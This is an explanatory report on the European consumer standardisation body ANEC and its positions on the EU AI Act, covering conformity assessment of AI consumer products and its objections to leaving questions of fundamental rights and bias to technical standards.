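# ANEC's positions on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2023 negotiations

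## Who is ANEC, and what was it responding to?

ANEC is a Brussels association that represents consumers in European standardisation, the writing of technical rules for products such as toys, toasters and lifts. Its name is short for European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI. Much of the law relied on technical standards, so it fell within ANEC's area of work. ANEC published several papers on it from 2021 to 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the text.

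### The association and its mandate

Founded in 1995, ANEC is a non-profit association under Belgian law. It says it exists because of the way Europe makes standards. The three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications), are private associations, and business interests dominate their work. CEN and CENELEC work through national delegations, and many countries have little or no consumer expertise to contribute. ANEC pools the available expertise at European level.

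ANEC's General Assembly can have one member from each of 34 countries: the EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and three candidates for EU membership. According to ANEC's *Annual Review 2021*, each member represents all the consumer organisations in their country, and the organisation listed next to their name is only a contact address.

The Commission and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) pay for ANEC's core work, and national consumer organisations contribute in kind, so the Commission was funding a critic of its own bill. ANEC rejects the charge that this makes it a puppet, citing an open dispute with the Commission over child testing in the standard for cigarette lighters. ANEC's AI work also received private funding from the European AI Fund and, starting in 2022, Germany's Mercator Foundation.

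ANEC holds the place that Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, reserves for an organisation representing consumers. The Commission awards that place by public call, and ANEC won it again for the period from 2021. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, the organisation may send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group and give an opinion on whether to adopt a standard. It cannot vote, because only national standards bodies take the final decisions in CEN and CENELEC. In 2021 it delivered 62 opinions on standards, 19 of them unfavourable.

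AI is a small part of ANEC's work. Its *List of comments 2023* has 132 entries under child safety and 80 under domestic appliances, on matters such as pushchairs, playground slides and the surface temperature of toasters. ANEC's AI papers take their approach from this product safety work, which involves considering how consumers actually use a product, including in ways the manufacturer did not intend, such as a toddler putting a finger into a machine.

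BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, has a much wider remit. It lobbies on consumer law and policy in general, from financial services and roaming charges to compensation for consumers, and its members are organisations, sometimes several from one country. The European Commission's *European and international consumer organisations* lists four consumer federations, of which only ANEC and BEUC meet the criteria for EU funding. The two are close. BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence (AI)* calls ANEC a "sister organisation", and by July 2021 they shared a street address. In the project that the Mercator Foundation financed, both campaigned to reform the standards system, while ANEC supplied the expert who sat in the drafting groups. Their closeness makes it easy to credit one with the other's demands. They shared some positions on the AI Act and divided other topics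 between them, and ANEC's first paper on the proposal referred readers to BEUC for several topics.

### What the Commission proposed

The April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few practices, among them social scoring by public authorities. The main requirements applied to high-risk systems: risk management, checks on training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbots, deepfakes and systems that claim to recognise emotions were subject to lighter transparency duties, so that people would know what they were dealing with. The Commission foresaw only voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

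The proposal set out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first depended on the EU product laws listed in Annex II, which covered products such as toys, machinery, lifts and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if it was one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law also already required an independent body to check the product before sale. A smart toy could therefore fall outside the high-risk tier if its maker was allowed to check it alone. ANEC criticised this gap in its first comments.

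The other route was Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. It included software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or decides on school admissions, along with various uses in policing, border control and the courts. For these uses, it made no difference whether the system belonged to a physical product.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

The Commission based the rules for the high-risk tier on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's model for product law since 2010. Under this model, the law sets goals, and technical standards supply the detail. Work on the cybersecurity of connected devices, such as smart toys and wearables, is a good example because ANEC took part from start to finish and has published a running account.

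The sequence begins with an essential requirement, which is a goal set in law. In October 2021 the Commission adopted rules that made cybersecurity requirements binding on internet-connected radio equipment, including requirements to protect personal data and guard against fraud. Rules at this level do not specify a type of encryption or a password length.

The Commission asks the standards bodies for that detail in a standardisation request, which they can refuse. A European standard written in response to such a request, to support an EU law, is called a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC accepted this request in September 2022, and a joint working group drafted three standards. ANEC took part in the group and objected that the drafts were too vague and that their "unless" clauses left manufacturers too much freedom. It declined to support the drafts, but CEN and CENELEC approved them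 in June 2024.

A standard approved by the standards bodies has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. In this case, the consultant who vets standards for the Commission had assessed the three standards negatively, partly on the same grounds as ANEC. The Commission cited them in January 2025 with restrictions, so some parts confer no presumption. ANEC got part of what it wanted despite losing the vote, which illustrates how much influence its seat gives it.

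Harmonised standards are voluntary. Manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but most prefer not to because they would then have to produce all the supporting evidence and arguments themselves.

Before a product is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. Manufacturers assess most consumer products themselves (self-assessment). For some riskier products, the law requires third-party assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product to declare to the authorities that it complies with EU law. Because so many of these declarations rest on self-assessment, ANEC regards the marking as only a claim by the manufacturer.

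The AI proposal adopted each of these steps. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, would follow harmonised standards, gain the presumption of conformity, go through a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking. If there were no suitable standards, the Commission could set its own technical rules, called common specifications.

The proposal used an existing procedure, but some of its requirements were new. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had long used harmonised standards and CE marking for product safety but had never used them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly is a different sort of question from whether a toy sheds small parts, which a test can settle. The proposal did not define what counts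 as unwanted bias, and under this model that task could well fall to a standards committee. ANEC's objections to giving standards committees such decisions came to dominate its work on the Act from October 2021.

### ANEC's position before the proposal

ANEC had been taking part in the Commission's discussions on AI for more than two years by then. In November 2018 the Commission appointed Chiara Giovannini, ANEC's Deputy Secretary-General, to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019. ANEC signed them but wanted binding law, and in a joint statement with BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now it welcomed them only as a first step.

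In 2020, ANEC had a chance to say which law it wanted when the Commission consulted on an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out the options before anyone drafts a bill. The options ranged from voluntary labels to legislation. Option 3, legislation, had three versions. Mandatory requirements could apply to one narrow category such as remote biometric identification (3.a), to high-risk applications (3.b) or to all AI applications (3.c).

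ANEC (2020) chose option 3.c in its reply of 1 September 2020. Every AI system would undergo a risk assessment, and the rules would become stricter as the risk rose, so a music recommender would face lighter rules than a surgical robot. The assessment would cover how likely a harm was and how soon it might occur. It would also cover the system's foreseeable use, meaning how consumers can reasonably be expected to use it, because the provider's intended use is a poor guide to a product that keeps learning. Assessors would need access to algorithms, code and data sets. ANEC wanted the law to refer expressly to the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before there is conclusive proof of harm.

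The reply also proposed six groups of consumer rights that would hold for all AI systems:

- transparency, explanation and objection
- accountability and control
- fairness
- safety and security
- access to justice
- reliability and robustness

ANEC was unenthusiastic about voluntary labels. A label is only as reliable as the rules and enforcement behind it, and a system that changes after purchase can stop matching its label.

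Under 3.b, somebody decides in advance which categories are dangerous, and a system outside them escapes the main requirements however it behaves. Under 3.c, each system is assessed first, and the result determines its category. This catches dangerous products that nobody thought to list, but it requires an assessment of every spam filter and photo app in Europe. ANEC did not estimate how large that burden would be.

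ANEC was not worried about standards at this stage. Its reply mentions them as a way to support risk assessment, and a month earlier ANEC had backed a CEN-CENELEC roadmap for AI standards. In April 2021 it joined JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had just set up to write those standards.

The Commission's proposal, published that same month, was close to option 3.b. ANEC had lost the argument over scope before the negotiations began, but it kept asking for requirements that covered all applications.

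### The papers and the negotiations

ANEC first responded to the proposal with comments on the text (ANEC, 2021). The comments and their entry in the *Annual Review* are dated July 2021, but ANEC's website dates them to June. In October, BEUC published a position paper, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). ANEC co-wrote the section on standards, and BEUC wrote the rest.

In November, ANEC signed a joint statement by civil society organisations. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, counts nine recommendations and 123 signatories. ANEC writes that it joined 114 others, and late signatures may explain the difference. In December, ANEC published its own position on standards, *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations of AI*, and presented it to JTC 21.

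ANEC also wrote a joint paper with the digital rights network EDRi and the European Disability Forum, *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The paper is undated, but its references show that it was written in December 2021 or later. The only record of the April 2022 amendments is ANEC's short description of them. ANEC gives only the title of its last comments, which were on the agreement between two Parliament committees. It is therefore much harder to establish what ANEC asked for in 2023 than in 2021.

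The law moved slowly at first. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records that the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position unanimously in December 2022. Parliament's political groups did not reach a common position until 27 April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, and the plenary confirmed Parliament's text in June. The final trilogue, the three-way negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, took more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

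| Date | ANEC's text | What is known of it | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | | | Commission adopts the proposal |
| July 2021 | Comments on the proposal | Full text | |
| October 2021 | Section on standards in BEUC's position paper, written with BEUC | Full text | |
| November 2021 | Joint civil society statement | Summaries by ANEC and AlgorithmWatch | |
| December 2021 | Position on the role of standards | Title and ANEC's summary | |
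| December 2021 or later | Joint paper on standards with EDRi and the European Disability Forum | Full text | |
| April 2022 | Amendments to the proposal | ANEC's summary | |
| 6 December 2022 | | | Council agrees its position |
| 2023, exact date unknown | Comments on the Parliament committees' agreement | Title | |
| 14 June 2023 | | | Parliament votes on its position |
| 8 December 2023 | | | Parliament and Council reach a deal |

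ANEC thus put most of its effort into the first year, when the Commission's draft was the main text under discussion. This was a sensible time to lobby, because neither Parliament nor Council had settled on changes. As a result, ANEC's most detailed papers address a version of the Act that the negotiators later rewrote.

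## Which AI products did ANEC want covered, and who should check them?

In its July 2021 comments, ANEC objected mainly to how the Commission's proposal treated consumer products. Manufacturers themselves would check most toys and appliances containing AI, and the Act's main requirements might not apply to many of these products. ANEC also wanted the law to take account of the hardware that AI runs on and how consumers actually use it.

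### Hardware and foreseeable use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined an AI system as software. ANEC accepted that some AI, such as a chatbot, is only software, but argued that the risk often depends on the connected device. It gave the example of facial recognition software, which can do little with a single low-resolution camera but becomes very risky with a night-vision camera or a network of many cameras.

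ANEC therefore proposed defining an AI system as "a combination of AI with hardware or other devices" that generates outputs. It added movements and actions to the list of outputs, which suits robots. The camera example is convincing, but the definition is poor because, read literally, it excludes the stand-alone software that ANEC had just acknowledged, and it does not define AI. A duty to assess software together with the devices it is meant for would have met ANEC's concern more simply. BEUC, by contrast, thought the Commission's definition suitably broad and wanted the accompanying list of AI techniques left unchanged.

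ANEC's other point about scope was that the proposal relied too much on the "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. The proposal also recognised "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. ANEC wanted to add foreseeable use, which would depend on:

- the technical and functional characteristics of the system
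- human behaviour and physical characteristics
- the system's relation to other products and its use with them
- the presentation of the product, because it influences how consumers behave

If a use is reasonably foreseeable, ANEC argued, the product should not cause harm, whether or not the provider intended that use.

A lonely child may start confiding in a doll sold as a storyteller, which is neither the doll's intended purpose nor what most people would call misuse. The proposal's definition of misuse was probably wide enough to cover this, so the new term added little by itself. Where the concept would apply mattered more. As BEUC pointed out, a system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk and what training data it needed, and a change of purpose triggered a new conformity assessment. Foreseeable misuse counted only later, when providers of high-risk systems managed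 risks and informed users. ANEC wanted foreseeable use to count at all these stages and in the bans on certain AI practices. BEUC similarly wanted assessors to be able to examine the "potential" or "foreseeable" use of any AI system.

### A talking doll under the 2021 text

Under the product route in Article 6 of the proposal, an AI system could be classed as high-risk only if a law listed in Annex II already required third-party assessment. Karathanasis (2023) writes in *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems* that this part of the bill received relatively little attention, mostly because the debate about it was so technical. ANEC, however, worked with these product laws routinely.

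ANEC objected that the existing laws' rules on who checks a product were designed for chemical, mechanical and similar risks. Legislators trying to prevent toddlers from choking on small parts, for example, had no reason to consider whether an outside body should check what a talking toy says. ANEC concluded that most AI consumer products would undergo only self-assessment by the manufacturer, "even if posing a high-risk to consumers".

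Suppose a manufacturer makes a doll that listens to a child and answers using AI. Under the 2021 text, its classification would have gone as follows:

1. The doll is a toy, and the Toy Safety Directive was among the laws in Annex II.
2. The speech software is one part of the doll, so it would also have to be a safety component. This means that it performs a safety function, or that its failure endangers people or property. The manufacturer would probably argue that a wrong answer endangers nobody. If the authorities treated the whole doll as an AI system, they could skip this step.
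3. The toy law would have to require third-party assessment. It let manufacturers check a toy themselves if they had applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise a notified body had to examine the toy. This manufacturer has applied the standards, so no notified body is involved.
4. Read literally, Article 6 therefore leaves the doll outside the high-risk tier. The manufacturer must make clear that the child is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and may sign up to a voluntary code of conduct. The requirements on risk management, training data and human oversight do not apply.

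This outcome is worse for the child than the one ANEC described. ANEC's wording suggests that the manufacturer would check its own product against the Act's requirements, but on the literal reading there would be no such requirements to check against. BEUC described the problem this way three months later, writing that connected toys, smart meters and virtual assistants were not classified as high-risk.

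The text also allowed another reading. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Article 43(3) let manufacturers of high-risk products keep that option if they also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the Act's own requirements. This provision makes sense only if a product can be high-risk even when its manufacturer may check it alone. On this reading, a doll that passed the second step would be high-risk and self-assessed, as ANEC had written. BEUC complained that the implications of Article 43(3) were unclear. The Commission adopted the second reading in 2026.

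Both organisations also asked for the Low Voltage Directive, which covers the safety of much household electrical equipment, to be added to Annex II. ANEC expected many AI consumer products to be domestic robots or home automation systems. The addition would have achieved nothing by itself, because the directive relies entirely on self-assessment. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, would have met the first condition of Article 6 but not the second. The request made sense only alongside ANEC's larger demand to stop using the old laws to identify dangerous AI.

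### Self-assessment or an independent check?

Article 43 set out who would check a high-risk system. For most uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider would check its own system. Biometric identification would need a notified body unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in products would follow the procedure in the relevant product law, with the Act's requirements added, so a notified body examining a lift would also examine its AI.

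ANEC repeated its 2020 request for a risk assessment of all AI products. The assessment would address uncertainties and assumptions, and cover risks to mental health, personal security and the environment, as well as risks from a lost connection. Its result would determine the conformity assessment module, one of the standard procedures in EU product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe eight main modules, labelled A to H. In module A, the manufacturer works without a notified body. In module B, a notified body examines the design, and in module H it is involved in both design and production. ANEC did not say which level of risk should lead to which module.

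BEUC wanted a simpler and stricter rule, with third-party assessment for every high-risk system and self-assessment only for the rest. Providers of high-risk systems would also have to send the assessment results to the authorities before sale and publish them. BEUC made this demand in a chapter it wrote without ANEC, and ANEC's comments contain no similar demand.

BEUC mainly argued that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company judging the product also wants to sell it as quickly as possible. It cited a survey by the International Federation of Inspection Agencies that found much better compliance among independently checked products, though inspection companies have an obvious interest in that finding. BEUC's own plan left part of the conflict in place, since providers would decide whether their own system was high-, medium- or low-risk. A manufacturer could rate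 its doll as low-risk to avoid the notified body. ANEC did not say who would carry out its initial risk assessment, so its plan may have had the same weakness.

Trade associations for makers of appliances, machinery and medical devices took the opposite view. They considered existing product law well suited to AI-enabled products and warned that a second set of requirements would duplicate or contradict the first, at a cost to manufacturers. They wanted high-risk status only for products that already needed third-party assessment under their own sector's law, the link ANEC had criticised. Their point about duplication is stronger for products such as surgical robots, whose design a notified body already examines, than for a doll that no outside body examines.

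Legislators later accepted part of each argument in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July. In the recitals, they described the Act's requirements as addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, without duplicating product law, but acknowledged that the Act and the machinery law might overlap. They therefore took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and directed the Commission to write equivalent ones into the machinery law by August 2028. The recitals also mention delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level. BEUC's rule would probably have worsened these delays because it would have needed far more notified bodies.

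### Data, learning systems and the CE marking

ANEC also saw a loophole in Article 42(1), under which a high-risk system was presumed to meet one of the data requirements if its provider had trained and tested it on data about the specific setting where it was meant to work. ANEC doubted that any AI system was closed enough for its provider to have total control over the data it used. It had the same doubt about Article 43(4), which exempted a system that kept learning after sale from a new conformity assessment if the provider had determined the changes in advance. These doubts are fair for a doll that learns from a child's conversation, but less so for a system that adjusts a few settings within fixed limits.

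ANEC also wanted to move the CE marking from products and packaging to the technical file, the manufacturer's record of how a product complies. It argued that consumers may mistake the marking for a sign of quality or safety. ANEC wanted this change for all consumer products, so the AI Act was poorly suited to making it.

ANEC's remaining requests concerned products already on sale. It again invoked the precautionary principle, this time to let authorities take temporary measures against suspect products. Providers would have to report any malfunction affecting consumer safety, and a European database would collect data on accidents and injuries. ANEC suggested funding inspections through mandatory fees, as in food safety law, and through fines. It also wanted authorities to share information about dangerous products with countries outside the EU, even where confidentiality rules currently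 prevent this.

### What the Act did with these demands

The Act adopted in 2024 rejected most of ANEC's requests on products. Some of the 2026 changes moved it further from ANEC's position.

| ANEC's request | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Define AI systems as AI combined with hardware | Speaks of a "machine-based system" instead of software; stand-alone software still counts |
| Add foreseeable use | Keeps intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
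| Assess the risk of all AI products | No; the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems |
| Stop relying on the assessment rules in older product laws | No; the third-party condition remains, and the 2026 amendment narrowed it |
| Add the Low Voltage Directive | No |
| Drop the presumption about training data | No; the 2026 amendment added another presumption, on cybersecurity |
| Drop the exemption for pre-determined learning | No |
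| Move the CE marking to the technical file | No; the marking must be visible, or digital for systems supplied digitally |
| Refer to the precautionary principle | No express reference |
| Report malfunctions that affect consumer safety | Only for high-risk systems, and only if serious harm results |
| Fund market surveillance better | Member states must provide adequate resources, but there are no mandatory inspection fees |

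The law has since moved slightly towards ANEC's position on foreseeable use. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such images are a reasonably foreseeable outcome and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. ANEC had criticised the bans in the 2021 proposal for depending too heavily on intention.

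The 2026 amendment also let the Commission's AI Office recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules, which resembles ANEC's ideas on funding. But the AI Office does not supervise general-purpose AI built into regulated products such as toys, so this power would not help an authority inspecting the doll.

### Toys and household devices in late 2026

The July amendment postponed the Act's requirements for AI in products until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). How they will affect the doll is clearer than it was in 2021, but the Commission's guidelines are a May 2026 draft that predates the amendment.

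In the draft, the European Commission takes the broader reading of the third-party condition. A product still counts as requiring third-party assessment if manufacturers may check it themselves only by applying harmonised standards. The Commission relies on a recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, under which a toy manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. Under this reading, the third step no longer keeps the doll out of the high-risk tier. The law firm Osborne Clarke considers this interpretation expansive and warns in *Artificial intelligence* that substantially more products may be high-risk than a straightforward reading of the Act suggests.

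The most important question now is whether the AI is a safety component. Under the amended definition, AI performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for convenience or user assistance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives music recommendation software in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. The draft guidelines count serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a talking doll that malfunctions and terrifies a child might qualify. It would be difficult to apply the definition to a doll that makes a child emotionally dependent while working as designed, because nothing has failed. ANEC's concept of foreseeable use could have covered that harm.

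Even if the doll is high-risk, its manufacturer may be able to check it without a notified body. The European Union confirmed in the amendment that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use one. To do without one, the manufacturer must apply harmonised standards for the toy's safety, plus harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by October 2026, and it covers the provider's quality management, which is a separate obligation. If the other standards are still missing in 2028 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, the manufacturer will need a notified body.

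The European Commission expects most AI in thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to stay outside the high-risk tier, because a failure usually causes only discomfort or a higher bill. It makes an exception for AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide or fire. It says smart door locks and child locks may also be high-risk, depending on their design and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", especially by children. This wording is close to ANEC's, but it appears only in a footnote to draft guidance.

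The July amendment makes devices that fall only under the radio equipment law, such as many smart thermostats, less likely to count as high-risk. A product no longer meets the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The radio equipment law already lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, even without harmonised standards. A thermostat whose AI could endanger someone may therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements, although general product safety law still applies.

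Some of the Act's protections could also stop applying to toys. The European Union requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements in those cases, and the toy law is one of the laws it can consider.

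## Why did ANEC object to leaving fundamental rights to technical standards?

The 2021 proposal would have required providers of high-risk AI to examine their data for "possible biases" but did not specify which biases were unlawful. ANEC came to fear that committees at CEN and CENELEC would decide this in a harmonised standard. It wanted Parliament and the Council to make such decisions and leave only the technical details to the committees.

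### How the position hardened

In its July 2021 comments, ANEC still saw standards as a way to protect rights. It expected European standards to "specifically address European values and fundamental rights" and not simply copy international ones. Its conditions were mostly about quality. Provisions had to be clear, unambiguous and replicable, with measurable requirements, so that assessors could judge a system objectively. ANEC admitted that this might be especially hard for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

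ANEC also wanted the Act itself to make non-discrimination mandatory. The Commission had turned most of the requirements in its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines into legal requirements for high-risk AI, but had not expressly included the one on inclusivity, non-discrimination and fairness.

Three months later, ANEC and BEUC wrote in their joint chapter on standards that harmonised standards must not "define or apply" fundamental rights, or legal and ethical principles. They did not explain why ANEC's position had changed so much. New legal scholarship may have played a part, since they quoted Martin Ebers, who had written that standardising AI means making ethical and legal decisions that need a political debate involving the whole of society.

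ANEC had already faced this problem on a smaller scale with a European standard on privacy by design. It had helped with the standard and supported it at the public enquiry stage in 2020, but was uneasy about the standard giving companies a presumption of conformity with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Who decides which biases are prohibited?

The chapter's main example was Article 10(2)(f), the provision on possible biases. ANEC and BEUC could not see how a technical standard would specify which biases the law prohibits or how a provider should mitigate them.

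For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the employer's criteria. A tool that makes no mistakes puts forward those 60 men and 40 women, so men succeed one and a half times as often as women. A tool that puts forward 50 of each makes the success rates equal, but it turns away at least ten qualified men and lets through at least ten women who do not meet the criteria.

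A standard can specify how to calculate these rates, but calculating them can't establish which tool is unlawfully biased. Under EU law on indirect discrimination, a court would ask whether the employer's criteria put women at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether those criteria were an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A strength test might be lawful for hiring firefighters but unlawful for hiring office staff, even if the rates were identical.

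The committee would also have to choose which groups to compare. In 2021, EU equality directives prohibited discrimination at work on grounds including age, disability and religion, but their rules on goods and services covered only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A single bias test for recruitment and credit scoring would therefore either leave out groups the law protects at work or include groups it does not protect in lending.

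ANEC and BEUC wanted the Act to contain more detailed rules instead, including rules on discrimination, though their chapter included no draft rules. Legislators would have struggled to write them too, because the same success rates can be lawful in one job and unlawful in another. But they could at least have specified which forms of discrimination a provider must look for, and voters could have held them responsible for that choice.

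### The case against relying on standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but ANEC and BEUC argued that few providers would ignore a committee's definition of bias. A provider that followed the standard would benefit from the presumption of conformity, which they described as reversing the burden of proof. Under Article 43, some providers could also avoid assessment by a notified body. A company that tested for more kinds of bias than the standard required would pay for the extra work and gain no further legal protection.

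ANEC and BEUC described the arrangement as a double delegation of power, in which Parliament and the Council would delegate decisions to the Commission, which would then delegate them to the standards bodies. They called the result "de facto regulation by private bodies" and a serious lack of democratic accountability. They noted that an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, had described standardisation as "legislative delegation in favour of a private standardisation body".

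That description came from *James Elliott*, a case about a building materials standard. The judgment also contains a counterargument, in a passage that ANEC and BEUC quoted in a footnote. It describes such a standard as "strictly governed" by the essential requirements in the law, and as initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission. This is reassuring when the law sets a definite goal, but an instruction to look for "possible biases" does little to constrain a standard.

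Consumer groups also lacked the money and national expertise to influence the result. ANEC and BEUC added that public authorities had withdrawn from much standardisation work. They asked for new articles in the Act so that consumer organisations would be systematically involved. This made sense as a fallback, since they expected standards to fill in the Act's requirements anyway, but adding consumer representatives would not resolve their main objection that committees should not decide questions of rights.

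Finally, ANEC and BEUC argued that more of the standards used in Europe were being written internationally because industry wanted single global standards. They said consumer groups had even less of a presence in international standards work, while countries that did not share European values were strongly represented, especially in AI. They gave no example of an international AI standard that had weakened protection in Europe.

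By August 2023 ANEC had a more concrete complaint, about the draft work programme of JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. The programme drew on international standards, but ANEC could not tell how the committee had judged that these met the Commission's request, and asked for reasons. It also asked how the committee would ensure that its standards complied with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection. The version sent to the Commission in September only partly reflected these comments.

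### Can a standard certify respect for rights?

ANEC objected that some of the gaps the AI Act left for standards to fill were not technical. Supporters of harmonised standards usually argue that companies need them to know what the law expects. An article in The European Files, a policy magazine, points out that the Act requires a risk management system without defining its scope or methods. According to the article, standards "fill these gaps" and help ensure that AI systems are safe and uphold fundamental rights. The first claim is convincing for technical gaps, since engineers are well placed to describe how to document a risk or repeat a test.

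ANEC's own work shows that a standard can sometimes put a right into practice. ANEC supported the Commission's request for a standard on accessible websites and apps. Those that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the EU's web accessibility law. The standard requires, for example, a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Legislators had already decided that people with disabilities must be able to use public bodies' websites, and the standard supplied a test. The October 2021 wording, under which standards must not even "apply" fundamental rights, seems to rule this out. The narrower objection, that committees should not decide what a right requires, is easier to defend.

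Recruitment software is harder to certify for bias than text is for contrast, partly because the provider does not control how an employer uses the software. Gornet and Maxwell noted that such certification would also be new for the EU. A certificate could reasonably confirm that a provider had run specified tests on specified groups, but not that a court would find no discrimination after an employer had chosen its own selection criteria.

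The first standard for the Act avoids much of this difficulty because it covers a provider's quality management, and checking procedures is work that a standards committee can do. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, and ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified. However, a company can have sound procedures and still sell a discriminatory product.

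The European Commission has defended the system by pointing to its own supervision. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it wrote that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They have no vote and do not draft, but they explain the law to the experts. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and about a dozen officials examined all the drafts in February 2025. After citation, Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection.

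This is more supervision than the phrase "regulation by private bodies" suggests. But the Commission also wrote that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements and the committee followed proper procedure. If the law does not specify which measure of bias to use, the reviewers have little basis for checking the committee's choice.

The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. The group had asked the Commission which organisations the JTC 21 experts worked for, and the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing this. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the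 standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent.

### The papers of December 2021 and 2022

ANEC continued the October argument in its December 2021 position paper. According to ANEC's summary, the New Legislative Framework was designed to give products access to the single market, and using it for AI raised questions. ANEC thought rights would be difficult to turn into technical standards, both in substance and in process. ANEC reports that the officers of JTC 21 welcomed the paper.

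*The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a joint paper by ANEC, the digital rights network EDRi and the European Disability Forum, published by EDRi, would confine standards for high-risk AI to technical performance, documentation and processes. They could include procedural matters where needed to interpret the Act. Standards could build in privacy, data protection and accessibility by design, but could not interpret fundamental rights. The three organisations feared that Article 10(2)(f) would let them do so.

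ANEC also wanted the organisations that use AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because many harms depend on the setting and the provider cannot fully foresee them. An employer, for instance, knows which applicants it attracts and what the job involves, so its assessment would address harms in recruitment better than a more detailed standard would.

The joint paper credits the phrase about "regulation by private bodies" to ANEC alone, but its footnote cites BEUC's October paper, and the sentence comes from the chapter that ANEC and BEUC wrote together.

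In its summary of the amendments it submitted in April 2022, ANEC called technical standards a useful part of the wider governance of AI, but it remained concerned about international standards taking priority over European ones. It was pleased that a draft opinion in Parliament's legal affairs committee and a compromise text from the Council presidency used the same wording to require that standards respect EU values and strengthen the EU's digital sovereignty. The summary does not mention a ban on standards that deal with rights, though the amendments may have included one.

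### Requesting standards before the law was settled

In June 2022 the Commission consulted on a draft request for AI standards while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. ANEC objected that definitions and requirements could change, and the standards committees would then have to redo their work. It also worried that legislators would feel pressure not to change the text once standards were published. It raised the same objections in 2023, when the Commission drafted a request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that was not yet final.

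The draft AI request reflected some of ANEC's earlier concerns about international standards and consumer involvement. ANEC wanted stronger wording on EU values because non-EU bodies and companies had many votes in the standards organisations. It also asked for funding to help under-represented groups take part, and for standards that took account of reasonably foreseeable use.

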